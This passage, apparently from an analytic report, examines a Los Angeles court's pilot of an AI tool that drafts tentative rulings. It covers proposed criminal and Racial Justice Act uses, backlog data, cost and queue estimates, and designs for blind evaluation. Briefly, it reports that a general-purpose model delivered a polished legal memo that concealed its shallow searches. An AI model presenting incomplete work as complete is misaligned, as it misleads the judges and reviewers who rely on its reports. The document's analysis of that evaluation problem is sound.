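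In a separate pilot, judges have been able since 16 March 2026 to order the parties in smaller eviction cases at the Stanley Mosk Courthouse to attend settlement conferences run by trained temporary judges, according to First Legal's *Superior Court of Los Angeles County Implements Unlawful Detainer Settlement Pilot*. A case that settles there may never need a ruling for Learned Hand to draft.

### The contract's plan for other divisions

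Officials treat the contract's plan for using the tool beyond civil cases as optional, and some of the court's leaders learned of it late. Jessner, who chairs the technology advisory committee, told CalMatters in May that she had only recently learned the tool might be used outside the civil division.

CalMatters does not name any motions for family or probate cases. Family judges decide divorces and child custody in a division separate from civil. Riff (2025) mentions having led both divisions in *Reflections on the civil division from the supervising judge*. A custody ruling depends on the child's best interests, which a judge assesses partly by listening to the parents. The judge can later change a wrong order, but by then the child may have spent months in the wrong home. Probate judges handle wills and conservatorships, in which a court gives one adult control over the affairs of another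 who can't manage them alone. That control can extend to where the person lives, so liberty is at stake in probate too.

The contract allows the criminal division to use the tool on two kinds of motion. One is a motion to suppress, in which the defendant asks the judge to exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. If officers searched a car without a warrant and found a gun, the prosecution would have to justify the search. The judge usually hears the officers testify and decides whether to believe them. The case may fail without the gun, and the defendant may well plead guilty if the judge admits it.

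A tool that works from the case file is poorly suited to suppression motions. Before the hearing, most of the file's information about the search is likely to come from police reports, so a summary would give the judge the officers' account before the defence lawyer had questioned them. California lets defendants appeal the denial of such a motion even after pleading guilty, but they may be in prison while they wait for a decision.

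People who have already been convicted can file motions for post-conviction relief, arguing, for example, that their trial lawyer was incompetent or that new evidence has emerged. These motions suit the software better than other criminal work because a judge may have to search thousands of pages of trial records for the few that matter. But the petitioners are often in prison and have no lawyer when they file, so a mistake by the tool could keep someone in prison and is less likely to be caught.

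Hochman read the contract and told CalMatters that these two uses were his "greatest concern", because a mistake could send someone to prison who should not be there or let someone off. His office prosecutes felonies in the county and opposes defendants on both kinds of motion, so he has a stake in how judges decide them, but his objection covers mistakes that favor either side.

Hochman accepts that courts will use AI and would give it routine, repetitive tasks. He is reluctant to let it analyse a case and reach conclusions because he doesn't know everything that goes into its answer. The same concern applies to summary judgment in civil cases, where the tool also analyses the case and proposes a result, but mistakes are more serious in criminal cases. If the tool made the same mistake in one out of 50 motions in both the civil and criminal divisions, a court might tolerate it in contract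 disputes but not in suppression hearings.

Criminal courts would still face AI errors if Learned Hand were kept out of them. CalMatters cites a Sacramento Bee report that AI caused mistakes in four prosecutions in Nevada County, California. KFI AM 640 mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina who resigned in February after submitting a document written almost entirely by AI. A tool that only checked the citations in the two sides' briefs could help a criminal judge catch such errors without proposing a ruling. As CalMatters describes it, the contract does not publicly distinguish between checking citations and drafting rulings.

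Even a very good result in the civil division would be weak evidence for these other uses. Slayton's condition is that the court first determine that the tool is effective in its present areas. Meeting that condition would show that the tool can summarise a summary judgment motion, but not that it can tell when a police report leaves out something important. The court would need a separate test for each new kind of motion, preferably on old cases. Officials would not describe in detail to CalMatters the criteria they would use.

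The court does not appear to have widened the pilot since June. In a September letter replying to Kralik, Riff (2026, *Los Angeles Superior Court*) wrote that human judicial officers would always make the adjudicative decisions, and still described AI as a research tool the court was evaluating. The one-year contract expires in early 2027, which leaves little time to test the tool in three more divisions unless the court renews it.

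### The Racial Justice Act dispute

The sharpest disagreement about the contract concerns post-conviction cases under California's Racial Justice Act. The 2020 act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the ground that racial bias affected it. Under the US Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a defendant who relies on the federal constitution has to prove intentional discrimination in their own case, which is very difficult. The California act removes that requirement.

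A defendant can win under the act by showing that a judge, lawyer, police officer, expert witness or juror displayed bias, or that someone used racially discriminatory language at the trial. A defendant can also win by comparing cases to show that prosecutors or judges treated people of one race more harshly than others who had done similar things. A 2022 law extended the act in stages to older convictions, and courts are now handling what CalMatters calls a wave of claims.

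People in state prison file these petitions directly with the court. A judge first considers whether the petition has enough merit to go further. If it does, the court appoints a lawyer, the two sides exchange briefs, and the judge holds hearings on the evidence before deciding whether to grant the petition.

In March 2026, Yvette Verastegui and Olivia Rosales, the two judges who lead the court's criminal branch, made their annual tour of courthouses to brief colleagues on workload and operations. Some judges first heard about the Learned Hand contract from their presentation. At a luncheon, Verastegui and Rosales said the tool could help with Racial Justice Act petitions in the future. According to one judge who was there, they said it could generate tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or advance it to the next stage.

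That judge, who spoke to CalMatters anonymously because of judicial conduct rules, called the idea "outrageous". The judge expected courts to get stuck on the tool's initial analysis, a worry others have raised about civil drafts, and thought the process would dehumanise petitioners and bring back a "one-size-fits-all style of justice". A second anonymous judge also remembered the presentation, and would not trust the tool to summarise such a petition or use it to do so.

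Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender in Los Angeles who specialises in these cases, thinks judges who reviewed the petitions with the tool would be doing something "highly problematic" and close to unethical. She argued that recognising words with racial undertones is far beyond what AI could do.

This is probably too strong as a claim about what the technology can do. The act's definition of discriminatory language includes comparing a defendant to an animal, and a current language model could search a long transcript for such comparisons and explain why they might be racist. It could also help sort the charging and sentencing records that a claim of unequal treatment depends on. Deciding what to make of a remark is harder. That may depend on who said it, what the jury had already heard and how the lawyers behaved throughout the trial, and a transcript preserves only part of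 this context.

The Racial Justice Act also complicates the complaint about uniform justice. Klapper has presented consistency as a goal, telling the Daily Journal, in remarks that Kralik quotes, that people in Richmond, Virginia and Richmond, California should get the same justice. The Act pursues a kind of consistency too, because it compares how the system treats people of different races. But a uniform tool would promote equal treatment only if it had no racial slant of its own.

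CalMatters gives reasons to doubt that. Large language models have shown racial and gender bias. One analysis found racial bias in software that the Los Angeles police used to predict crime, and another found that COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, was more likely to label Black people as risky than white people with similar records. Both programs are statistical systems that work very differently from a language model reading a petition, so they are indirect evidence about Learned Hand. But they show that bias can go unnoticed in a tool that courts or police already rely on. A biased tool might distort the answer in most cases, but here the judge is also looking for bias itself.

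The risk is greater because Verastegui and Rosales reportedly proposed using the tool when a judge first screens a petition. At that stage, the prisoner may have written the petition alone, perhaps without the transcript, and no appointed lawyer is there to point out omissions in a draft denial. Wrongly recommending denial is also a more serious error than wrongly advancing a weak petition, because the claim may end there if the judge agrees, whereas a weak petition takes up a lawyer's time before the judge rejects it.

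A court worried about the backlog could respond by letting the tool recommend only that a petition go forward. Judges would read the remaining petitions without a draft. This would speed up the strongest claims, which is the best reason for using software here, but judges might come to regard the petitions the tool did not recommend as weak.

Slayton and Klapper both denied to CalMatters that the court has any plans to use the tool for these petitions. A court spokesperson later confirmed by email that the contract would permit it, "but that possibility has not commenced in any way". These statements can all be true, but the denials do not explain why the two senior judges who lead the criminal branch presented this possible use to their colleagues at a luncheon.

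Klapper told CalMatters that his company would have to develop any Racial Justice Act module jointly with the court and evaluate it for bias. He described the stakes as extremely high and said he was even more hesitant than usual about criminal cases. He was more eager in his emails to another court, which CalMatters obtained.

### Riverside's narrower test

The Riverside County Superior Court, east of Los Angeles, signed a $10,000 agreement with Learned Hand in February 2026. Klapper proposed to two of the court's executives, Jason Galkin and Sarah Hodgson, that it begin with a common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes". He suggested that Hodgson list the motions and workflows "that generate the most pain" and gave the Racial Justice Act as one example. So Klapper had himself raised the Act as a possible use for the tool, although he was right that Los Angeles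 had no plans to use it that way.

Hodgson replied about two weeks later with a list of the most laborious motions, those "that want to drive us into retirement". They included discovery motions, which are disputes about what evidence each side must share, and motions about attorney fees, in which a judge may have to go through months of a lawyer's bills. For criminal cases, the court suggested concentrating on "things with the largest paper records" and mentioned death penalty habeas petitions and parole revocation. A habeas petition asks a court to decide whether someone's imprisonment is lawful. In a parole revocation case, a judge decides whether someone who has broken the conditions of release should return to custody.

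These choices are based on the burden on staff, which grows with the number of pages. That is a sensible way to find work where software would save time, but it doesn't account for the harm the software's errors could do. Fee motions and death penalty petitions can both be very long, but an error on a fee motion costs somebody money, while an error on a death penalty petition could contribute to an execution.

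Riverside has been more cautious than the emails suggest. It has given access to seven civil and probate attorneys, who mainly use the tool to draft research memos. Galkin, the court's chief executive, said that staff were "kicking the tires on the product" and were not using it to draft tentative rulings. He had no criteria for expanding its use because he did not yet know whether the court would do so. The question for now was whether the tool helped staff with their work.

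Los Angeles restricts the tool to one division but lets it draft tentative rulings there. Riverside already uses it in probate, which Los Angeles has left for later, but does not let it draft rulings. A memo can still frame a question badly or leave out a witness, so Riverside's limit does not remove the risk, but a person has to write the proposed decision and therefore has to work out who should win and why. That may protect a tenant without a lawyer better than confining the tool to civil cases.

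## Whether faster preparation would shorten court delays

Learned Hand can shorten a delay only when a case is waiting for someone to read the papers, research the law or write. Civil cases in Los Angeles also wait for hearing slots, courtrooms and staff. Official figures leave little doubt that the number of unresolved cases is growing, but they do not show how much each cause contributes.

### Filings and unresolved cases

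Ricardo Ocampo, the court's assistant presiding judge, told a lawyers' seminar in May that civil filings rose from 170,000 in 2022 to 295,000 in 2025 and could reach about 355,000 in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Judges warn of mounting strain on California courts at defense counsel seminar* (2026). That is growth of about 20% a year, or 74% from 2022 to 2025, slightly more than the 67% that Tapia gave in March.

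The Judicial Council of California's *Trial Court Operational Metrics 2026 Report* (2026) has the latest official figures, which cover the year to June 2025. The clearance rate is the number of cases a court resolves divided by the number it receives. The Council's *2026 Court Statistics Report* (2026) puts the line between limited and unlimited cases at $35,000.

| Los Angeles civil cases | Filed 2023–24 | Filed 2024–25 | Resolved 2024–25 | Clearance rate 2024–25 |
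|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (over $35,000) | 99,791 | 110,774 | 92,434 | 83% |
| Limited (up to $35,000) | 101,559 | 132,511 | 108,053 | 82% |
| Evictions | 46,825 | 41,059 | 47,218 | 115% |
| Small claims | 25,720 | 25,271 | 25,935 | 103% |

Summary judgment motions and class actions mostly fall under unlimited cases. The court resolved about 1,000 more unlimited cases than in the previous year, but filings rose by 11%, so the clearance rate fell from 92% to 83%. The court received about 18,000 more unlimited cases than it resolved. The Judicial Council of California estimates the backlog at only 9,007 because it counts only the drop in the clearance rate since the previous year. By the same method, limited cases have no backlog, although the court received about 24,000 more of them than it resolved.

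Of the unlimited cases that ended that year, 64% had taken less than 12 months, 78% less than 18 months and 87% less than two years. The state's goal is 75% within 12 months. Los Angeles is close to the state average on all three measures. But these percentages leave out cases that are still open, so a growing backlog may not affect them for another year or two.

The average caseload in a courtroom for unlimited civil cases rose from 443 in December 2014 to 847 in December 2023, the Daily Journal reported. By January 2026 it was about 1,100, according to *No trial backlog when everyone does their part* (Riff, 2026).

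Part of that last increase comes from a reorganisation. In 2013, after a severe budget cut, the court sent personal injury cases to a few "hub" courtrooms, where they received little attention. At their peak, the hub courtrooms held about 50,000 cases. The court has since returned those cases to ordinary courtrooms, and Riff announced that the hub would close on 3 April 2026. The judges who received the cases would have become busier even if filings had not grown.

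### Waits for motions and trials

Tapia has named the time between a motion's filing and its hearing as one of the civil division's key measures, according to Advocate Magazine. The court does not appear to publish an average, so the best evidence comes from people who use the calendar. Mandel (2025), a judge in Santa Monica, writes in *The Independent Calendar Court experience* that discovery motions "often cannot be set for several months".

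Waiting for a motion to be heard can also delay the trial. Olivier Taillieu, a Los Angeles lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's *Attorneys welcome LA Superior Court reforms but warn backlogs persist* (2025), said that lawyers often cannot get a hearing before their trial date, so they book one after it and then ask the judge to postpone the trial. If the supermarket's summary judgment motion could be heard two months earlier, the shopper might keep the original trial date or learn sooner that there would be no trial. This is the strongest reason to expect faster preparation to shorten whole lawsuits as well as the wait for a ruling.

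Faster preparation would shorten delays only where preparation is what holds up the hearing, which may vary by courtroom and type of motion. On 3 August 2026, for example, one department of the Santa Clara County Superior Court (2026) offered its first summary judgment hearing on 17 November and its first discovery hearing on 16 February 2027. Discovery motions usually take less preparation than summary judgment, so the longer wait probably reflects how many hearing slots the department sets aside for each type of motion. In that case, faster drafting would shorten the wait only if the judge opened more slots.

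In Los Angeles, Riff has linked waits for hearings to the limited capacity of research attorneys. If a judge schedules only as many motions as the attorneys can prepare, a tool that speeds up their work could allow more hearings. The six judges would still have to add those hearings to their calendars, and the court has not said whether any of them has.

Waits for trial mostly have causes other than slow preparation. Riff wrote in January that for at least six months his department had found a courtroom for every trial-ready case without delay. Judges who manage their own cases from start to finish are under more pressure. Most schedule five to seven trials every Monday, expecting nearly all to settle, and many add four to six trials about defective cars later in the week. When too many fail to settle, some have to wait because a judge can hold only one trial at a time, which a drafting tool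 cannot change.

Those judges also hear motions and status conferences in the morning, so trials often start at 9:30 or 10 a.m. Mandel estimates that a trial lasting 7 to 10 court days in a courtroom reserved for trials may take 10 to 12 or more in an ordinary one. Preparing motions faster would not shorten those hearings unless better tentative rulings persuaded more lawyers not to argue.

### Judges, staff and funding

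Vacant judgeships limit both hearings and trials. The Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Vacancy Report* (2026) listed 13 vacancies in Los Angeles on 1 January, 27 in its June edition and 23 in its August edition. Retirements are a large part of the reason. Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court sees wave of retirements as longtime judges depart* (2026) reported that 20 judges and commissioners were due to leave between January and the end of May. The vacancy counts cover the whole court, and only the governor or the voters can fill the positions.

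Officials disagree about whether Los Angeles has enough judgeships. Ocampo said the 154 or 155 judges in civil work were substantially fewer than statewide benchmarks suggest. But in 2024 Assemblyman Tom Lackey, citing the state's 2022 assessment, complained of "that many excess judgeships" in the county and wanted to move some inland, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmaker wants LA to give judge positions to inland counties* (2024). Both could be right, because the state's assessment covers every division. Criminal filings had fallen enough for the court to close about 15 criminal courtrooms, while civil filings have grown rapidly since 2022. Pineda reported that the court has moved four judicial officers to civil calendars.

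The court has added research attorneys. In July 2025 it employed 170 people in its main attorney grade, up from 151 a year earlier, and its vacancy rate had fallen from 17% to 6%, according to the Judicial Council of California. It also had 20 senior attorneys, five supervising attorneys and 30 law clerks. These people serve the whole court, and some may do work other than research. In the same year, the court's clearance rate for unlimited cases fell by eight points, so the extra help with preparation was not enough to keep up with filings.

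Other shortages are worse, and a drafting tool can't relieve them. The court had 333 court reporters, who make the official record of hearings and trials, for 432 posts. It had 209 interpreters in the main grade for 322 posts.

Several of these shortages result from a lack of money. In 2024–25 the court received $725 million under the state's workload formula, or 91.7% of its assessed need, which left it about $66 million short. The formula used average filings from 2020–21 to 2022–23, before much of the growth in civil filings, so it probably understates what the civil division needs now.

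### The value of time saved

No public figures show how much time Learned Hand saves in Los Angeles, so this example uses invented inputs. Suppose that preparing motions takes half of a judge's working time, and that the tool cuts preparation time by 40% but checking its output takes 10% of the original preparation time. The net saving is 30% of preparation time, or 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the judge's working time. The same work would then take 85% as long, so the judge could handle 1/0.85 − 1, or about 18%, more work. Across six judges, that is roughly the capacity of one extra judge.

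A draft study in the Judicial Council of California's *Materials for August 20, 2026* (2026) proposes counting 431 minutes of case work a day, 212 days a year, for each California judge. Fifteen per cent of that is about 65 minutes a day. Over a year, the six judges would gain about 1,370 hours in total. At the pilot's price of roughly $314,000, that is about $230 per hour gained.

The result depends heavily on how much of a judge's time goes to preparation. That share might be only a fifth, because research attorneys already do much of the work. The same 30% saving would then raise the judges' capacity by about 6%, or 0.4 of a judge across all six. The attorneys might save much more time, but that would produce more rulings only if the judges had time to review the extra work. If judges read every important filing themselves, as careful review requires, checking could use up most of the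 saving.

Experiments offer some support for the assumed 40%. Schwarcz and colleagues measured productivity gains among law students using a specialised legal tool. If those gains came entirely from speed, the students needed 28% to 53% less time on five of the six tasks. But they were completing set assignments and weren't responsible for a ruling. A trial with research attorneys that timed both the draft and the review would be a much better guide.

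Judges may also spend the saved time on something other than extra motions. The draft workload study included a survey of 310 judicial officers in 17 other California courts. Of nine questions about whether they had enough time, the one about lunch and breaks scored lowest, at 2.95 out of 5. A judge who gained an hour a day might reasonably use some of it for breaks or for reading the briefs more carefully, which might improve rulings without speeding them up.

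The court could instead hire more research attorneys. If one costs $200,000 a year including benefits, again an invented figure, the contract would pay for about one and a half attorneys. If an attorney works about 1,500 hours a year, each hour costs about $130, and the tool would have to save about 400 attorney hours for each of the six judges to cover its price. Saving a quarter of an attorney's year per judge is possible but difficult.

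Riverside's $10,000 agreement is far easier to justify. At the same hourly cost, the tool would need to save each of Riverside's seven attorneys only 11 hours a year to break even. Riverside may be getting a trial price, and Los Angeles would not have to pay again for any development work included in the pilot's fee. Any decision to expand the tool should therefore be based on the price of the next year's service.

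### How waits respond to extra capacity

When a court is nearly full, a small change in capacity can have a large effect on waiting times. A standard formula for a simple queue makes this clear:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the average number of motions that arrive each day, μ is the average number the judge can decide in a day, and W is the average number of days from a motion's arrival to its decision. If an average of 0.95 motions arrive each day and the judge can decide one, W is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 days. The judge has only 5% of capacity to spare, so a few difficult motions can delay many others.

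| Invented scenario | Motions arriving a day (λ) | Motions the judge can decide a day (μ) | Average wait in days (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Capacity rises 5% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 10 |
| Capacity and filings both rise 5% | 0.9975 | 1.05 | 19 |
| Only filings rise 5% | 0.9975 | 1.00 | 400 |
| Capacity rises 18% | 0.95 | 1.18 | 4 |
| Capacity rises 18% and filings 20% | 1.14 | 1.18 | 25 |

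A 5% gain in capacity halves the wait, but a 5% rise in filings almost cancels the improvement. Without the tool, the same rise would have pushed the wait to 400 days. The tool could therefore help a court even if litigants noticed no improvement.

The last row combines the 18% gain from the earlier example with a 20% rise in filings, about what Ocampo projected for 2026. On these assumptions, a year of growth at the current rate would leave the wait longer than it was at the start.

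The formula simplifies how a court works. It assumes one judge who takes motions in order, motions that arrive at random, decision times that vary in a particular way, and rates that stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. In practice, judges move urgent matters forward. A 400-day wait would also take years to develop, and well before then lawyers would settle cases or give up on some motions. And because summary judgment requires 81 days' notice, the supermarket could not get a ruling in four days, however much computing power the court used.

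The example also treats a 20% rise in filings as a 20% rise in motions. Many of the new cases are debt collections, in which defendants often never respond, so there may be nothing to argue about. Growth in injury or employment cases would add more motions per case.

The formula depends only on the difference between μ and λ, so reducing the number of motions works as well as deciding them faster. Orange County has done this by sending discovery disputes to short informal conferences before anyone files a full motion. Its presiding judge, Sheila Hanson, said 91% of them end without a motion hearing and that hearing delays fell by about 90 days in participating courtrooms, the Daily Journal reported. Many Los Angeles judges hold similar conferences, according to Mandel. Hanson's figures come from the court itself and may partly reflect other changes, but no comparable figure exists for Learned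 Hand.

Tapia has suggested reducing the number of hearings in each case. Holding two fewer hearings in each of the roughly 72,000 unlimited cases resolved in 2023 would have freed about 144,000 hearing slots. Reducing hearings would take staff time and attention that could otherwise go to the AI tool, though a court could do both.

### Klapper's forecast of more lawsuits

Klapper argues against relying on new staff because he expects AI to bring more lawsuits. He told CalMatters that new staff could not keep pace with "the exponential increase that's coming". In an interview with Ambrogi, he based this forecast on the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something cheaper or more efficient to use can increase total demand for it. If AI cuts the cost of writing a complaint from thousands of dollars to almost nothing, people may sue over losses they would once have accepted.

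Filings in Los Angeles have grown by a steady percentage over the past three years, so "exponential" is accurate. At 20% a year, they would double in less than four years. Lawsuits in Los Angeles and Orange counties reached their highest level since 2016 last year, according to a study by the legal analytics company Lex Machina that Legal Newsline reported. But the figures do not show that AI caused the increase. Ocampo attributed much of it to debt collection, claims over defective cars, personal injury and wrongful termination. Companies that file debt claims in bulk may well use AI, but they were already filing in bulk long before language models existed.

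There is better evidence that AI is adding work within cases. James Rigali, a judge in Santa Barbara, told the May seminar that people without lawyers increasingly file AI-generated pleadings and motions that burden court staff. Judicial officers in the state's draft workload study also cited such filings as one reason cases take longer. A count of new lawsuits would not include this work, because a tenant could file five chatbot-written motions in a single case.

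Some of this extra work is desirable. A tenant who once ticked a box on a form might now explain the landlord's failure to make repairs and cite the right statute. Riff has described rising filings as a sign that people have faith in the court. Learned Hand could help a judge find the one good argument in a long, repetitive filing, which may be a better use of the tool than drafting more rulings.

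Klapper's argument also applies to his own product. If judges decided motions in weeks instead of months, lawyers who now avoid filing motions because of the wait might start filing them again, and some of the time saved would go to the additional motions. Klapper has a commercial interest in the forecast, but the court needs to plan for growth whatever its cause.

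## How the court will judge success

Slayton told CalMatters in May that the court will evaluate Learned Hand every quarter to decide how to use it in future, but did not specify what the evaluation involves. A court spokesperson later said by email that the tool must meet "the same substantive expectations applied to law clerks and research attorneys". The spokesperson listed accurate legal research, sound analysis, neutral and "judge-ready" writing, and reliable work product.

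The court does not appear to have published any numerical thresholds, error counts or targets for saving time. The pilot began in February, so it should have had about three quarterly reviews by early December. The court does not seem to have released results from any of them or announced whether it will renew or cancel the contract.

The expectations for clerks are a sensible starting point, since the tool does similar work. But a supervisor can judge a clerk's analysis by reading a few memos and discussing them with the clerk, while a court buying software for many judges needs to decide how much unsound analysis is too much. If the tool made serious errors on three of 60 motions, one official might call that 95% success and another might stop the pilot. Without a threshold set in advance, both could claim to be applying the court's criteria.

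### Four meanings of success

Success could mean accurate drafts, time saved, shorter waits for litigants, or rulings that are as fair and independent as before. The published criteria mainly cover accuracy.

| Meaning of success | A possible measure | Do the published criteria cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate drafts | Serious errors and omissions per motion | Yes, but without a threshold |
| Time saved | Staff and judges' hours per motion, including checking | No |
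| Shorter waits | Days from filing a motion to its hearing | No |
| Fairness and independence | Errors against each side, and how often judges reject a flawed draft | Only in part, through "neutral" writing |

The pilot could pass on one measure and fail on another. If the tool writes a flawless memo on the supermarket's motion, but the research attorney takes as long to check it as to write one, the tool hasn't saved any time. Even if it saves the attorney five hours, the shopper will wait just as long unless the judge opens more hearing slots.

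Judges could become less independent while the court's other measures seem to improve. A judge who stopped reading the briefs and adopted every draft from the tool would rule faster, and the court might take the high adoption rate as proof that the drafts were good.

An experiment in Ho and Martin's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) suggests that the criterion of "judge-ready" writing could even make review harder. They asked Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, to analyse a federal agency's response to 88,800 public comments on its withdrawal of environmental regulations. In 18 minutes, the model produced a structured memo with quotations and precise citations. Ho and Martin discovered only by inspecting its steps that it had retrieved just the top ten results for each search. A judge who saw only the memo could not have known what was missing, so an evaluation should cover the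 tool's searches as well as its writing.

The criteria also leave out some of the court's aims. Learned Hand's March release said the partnership would explore the tool's effect on "efficient case management", and the Los Angeles Times, in a passage that Briefly reproduced, mentioned clearing backlogs. The court may be recording time savings privately. But if it judges the tool only by the published criteria, it could declare the pilot a success without knowing whether cases moved faster.

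### A blind test on decided motions

For each type of motion, the court could draw decided motions at random from closed cases so that nobody could pick the easy ones. Staff would then have to reconstruct each file as it stood just before the tentative ruling, without the ruling or anything later that gives away the result, such as a notice of appeal.

Even if the court removes a ruling from the case file, the tool might find it in a search, since tentative rulings often appear online, or a language model might have been trained on it. The judge's writing samples could also include it. The court could reduce these risks by choosing motions decided after the models' training ended and limiting legal research to sources available when each motion was decided.

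For each motion, the court would need a memo from the tool, one from a research attorney working without it and one from an attorney using it. The comparison between the two attorneys' memos matters most, because the court expects its staff to work with the tool. Neither attorney should have worked on the case before.

Staff would put the memos into the same format and remove anything that identified the author. Research attorneys or retired judges from outside the pilot could then grade them without knowing who or what wrote each one. They would look for missing facts, wrong legal standards and authorities that do not support the point they are cited for. An error would count as serious if it could have changed the ruling. Asking graders to guess which memos came from the tool would show whether the blinding had worked.

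A useful model is the blind study in which contracts professors compared AI answers with their peers'. Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, wrote questions like those they hear in office hours, and Salinas et al. (2026) selected 40. The professors preferred the AI answers in 75% of the comparisons, according to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026).

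The professors also flagged answers that could mislead or harm a student. Ho and Martin report that the professors rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, but nearly 40% of one professor's answers. Because experts vary so widely, the tool would look excellent if the court compared it with only one weak research attorney. The human memos should therefore come from several attorneys with different levels of experience.

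### Agreement with the earlier ruling

A test without graders could count how often the tool reached the same result as the judge, but it would treat every past ruling as correct.

A study of debt cases from the same court shows why that is risky. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the court's judges and research attorneys on a different AI tool, the Default Assistant. It checks requests for default judgment, which a creditor can win when the person it sues never responds. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented it, such as a lawsuit filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

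If 4% of past rulings on some type of motion were wrong, a tool that got every motion right would agree with the judges 96% of the time. A tool that repeated all the judges' mistakes would score higher, at 100%. The error rate may well be lower for contested motions than for default cases, because the court's attorneys spend an average of only four minutes on each default case and no opponent points out defects.

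Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students independently assess each case against seven legal requirements. The students' majority view, rather than the court's decision, served as the answer key. On five of the requirements, the students agreed 88% to 97% of the time. Graders would probably disagree more about a whole summary judgment motion, which takes more judgment than a checklist.

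Even careful legal work can be incomplete. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court included a 43-page appendix listing federal offices whose heads were protected from removal. Ho and Martin describe how an AI research system at Stanford repeated the search in less than an hour. It found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. About a decade after the dissent, the Supreme Court struck down the law that protected one of the eight. A grader using the appendix as the answer key would have marked all eight as errors.

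When a tool and a judge disagree about the law, the tool may be right. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model an experimental case that human judges had already decided, and the model followed the law more accurately than they did. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a case about whether Kansas or Nebraska law should govern the damages from a car accident. Changing the accident's location changed GPT-5's answer every time. The same change shifted the judges' decisions by 48 percentage points under a strict rule and nine under a more flexible standard, but there were so few judges that even the larger shift could have been chance.

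People may want more from a judge than strict adherence to the law. *Judge AI* also found that the model decided much like a group of students, whom few people would consider qualified to be judges. When a draft disagrees with the past ruling, a grader should therefore reread the file rather than automatically count the disagreement for or against the tool. Some agreements need the same check, because a draft could match the judge's decision to deny the supermarket's motion only because the tool had misread a cleaning log.

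### What a small test can prove

Suppose that graders check the tool's work on 60 decided motions and find no serious errors. This is encouraging, but it does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the motions are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n motions is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which

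(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 60 motions, p is 4.9%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of motions, gives almost the same answer, 3/60 or 5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

A clean test of 60 motions therefore can't rule out a serious error rate of about 5%, or one motion in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but the court would need about 300 clean motions to lower that upper limit to 1%. If graders found one serious error in 60 motions, the limit would rise to about 8%. Graders also miss some errors, and if they caught only 80% of the serious ones, the limit after a clean test of 60 would be about 6%.

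These limits apply only to the kinds of motion in the test. Testing the tool on 60 slip-and-fall motions would reveal little about how it handles class-action settlements. The court could combine the quarterly tests. Four clean rounds of 60 would lower the limit to about 1.25%, but only if the tool stayed the same all year. Ho and Martin recommend recording the model and version used, since an update can make earlier results obsolete.

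Rare errors are hard to measure even in fairly large studies. Worledge and colleagues compared 204 case reviews by people using the Default Assistant with 204 by people without it. Only 11 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to block the judgment. The assisted reviewers correctly rejected nine of these cases (82%) and the unassisted reviewers eight (73%).

Testing for unfairness takes even more motions. Suppose the tool makes serious errors in 4% of motions involving someone without a lawyer and in 2% of other motions. The court would need about 1,100 motions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

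A more efficient test is to change one detail of a file and run it again. Worledge and colleagues tested their tool on 155 cases, replacing the defendants' names with ones that suggested different races and genders. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The Los Angeles court could give Learned Hand the same opposition twice, once signed by a lawyer and once by the tenant. Comparing the results would show whether the tool treats unrepresented people differently, but not how well it handles the weaker briefs they often write.

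### Comparison groups and the company's interest

The court has not reported a comparison group for the pilot. If the six judges ruled faster this winter than last, the cause could be the tool, the additional research attorneys or a change in their cases. Comparing them with other judges would not isolate the tool's effect either if the court chose six who were unusually efficient or keen on technology.

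A better design would compare each judge's work with and without the tool. The court could randomly assign half of a judge's motions to preparation with the tool and half to the usual method, then compare the hours spent and the errors found. It could start with motions already decided and move to live ones later. The results would still apply mainly to judges like these six, but they would separate the effect of the tool from that of who was using it.

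The court already takes part in this kind of research. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a randomised trial at the court of redesigned eviction notices, combined with text-message reminders and free remote access to court documents. Stanford researchers will also evaluate the Default Assistant and an AI tool that refers people to legal help. Tapia called the work "rigorous" and practical.

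In the first controlled study of the Default Assistant, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the tool, and students spent 26% less time on each legal requirement. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some on questions that unassisted reviewers had answered correctly. The students had up to ten minutes per case, and a debt case review based on a fixed checklist is much easier to grade than a draft ruling. But the study measured what people did with the tool, which is also what the court should measure for Learned Hand.

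The pilot also has no reported comparison with other software. Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's AI survey tool and Claude Fable 5 to compare open-meeting laws in ten states, and Claude's answers were substantially more complete and accurate for at least seven. That was a single query, but it suggests that specialised legal products do not always outperform general ones. About a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered CalMatters' records requests use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Even if Learned Hand does well in Los Angeles, the court will not know whether a cheaper product would have done as well.

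Learned Hand would benefit from a favourable result, because the court could renew the contract or extend it to more judges, and success in the country's largest trial court would help sell the product elsewhere. The company already benefits from the pilot. In its March release, Klapper said that the court had put Learned Hand through "a rigorous evaluation" and that the company had earned the court's confidence. Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper*, a biography of the founder, lists the court among the places where the technology is "currently deployed", although the court's spokesperson said implementation was months or years away.

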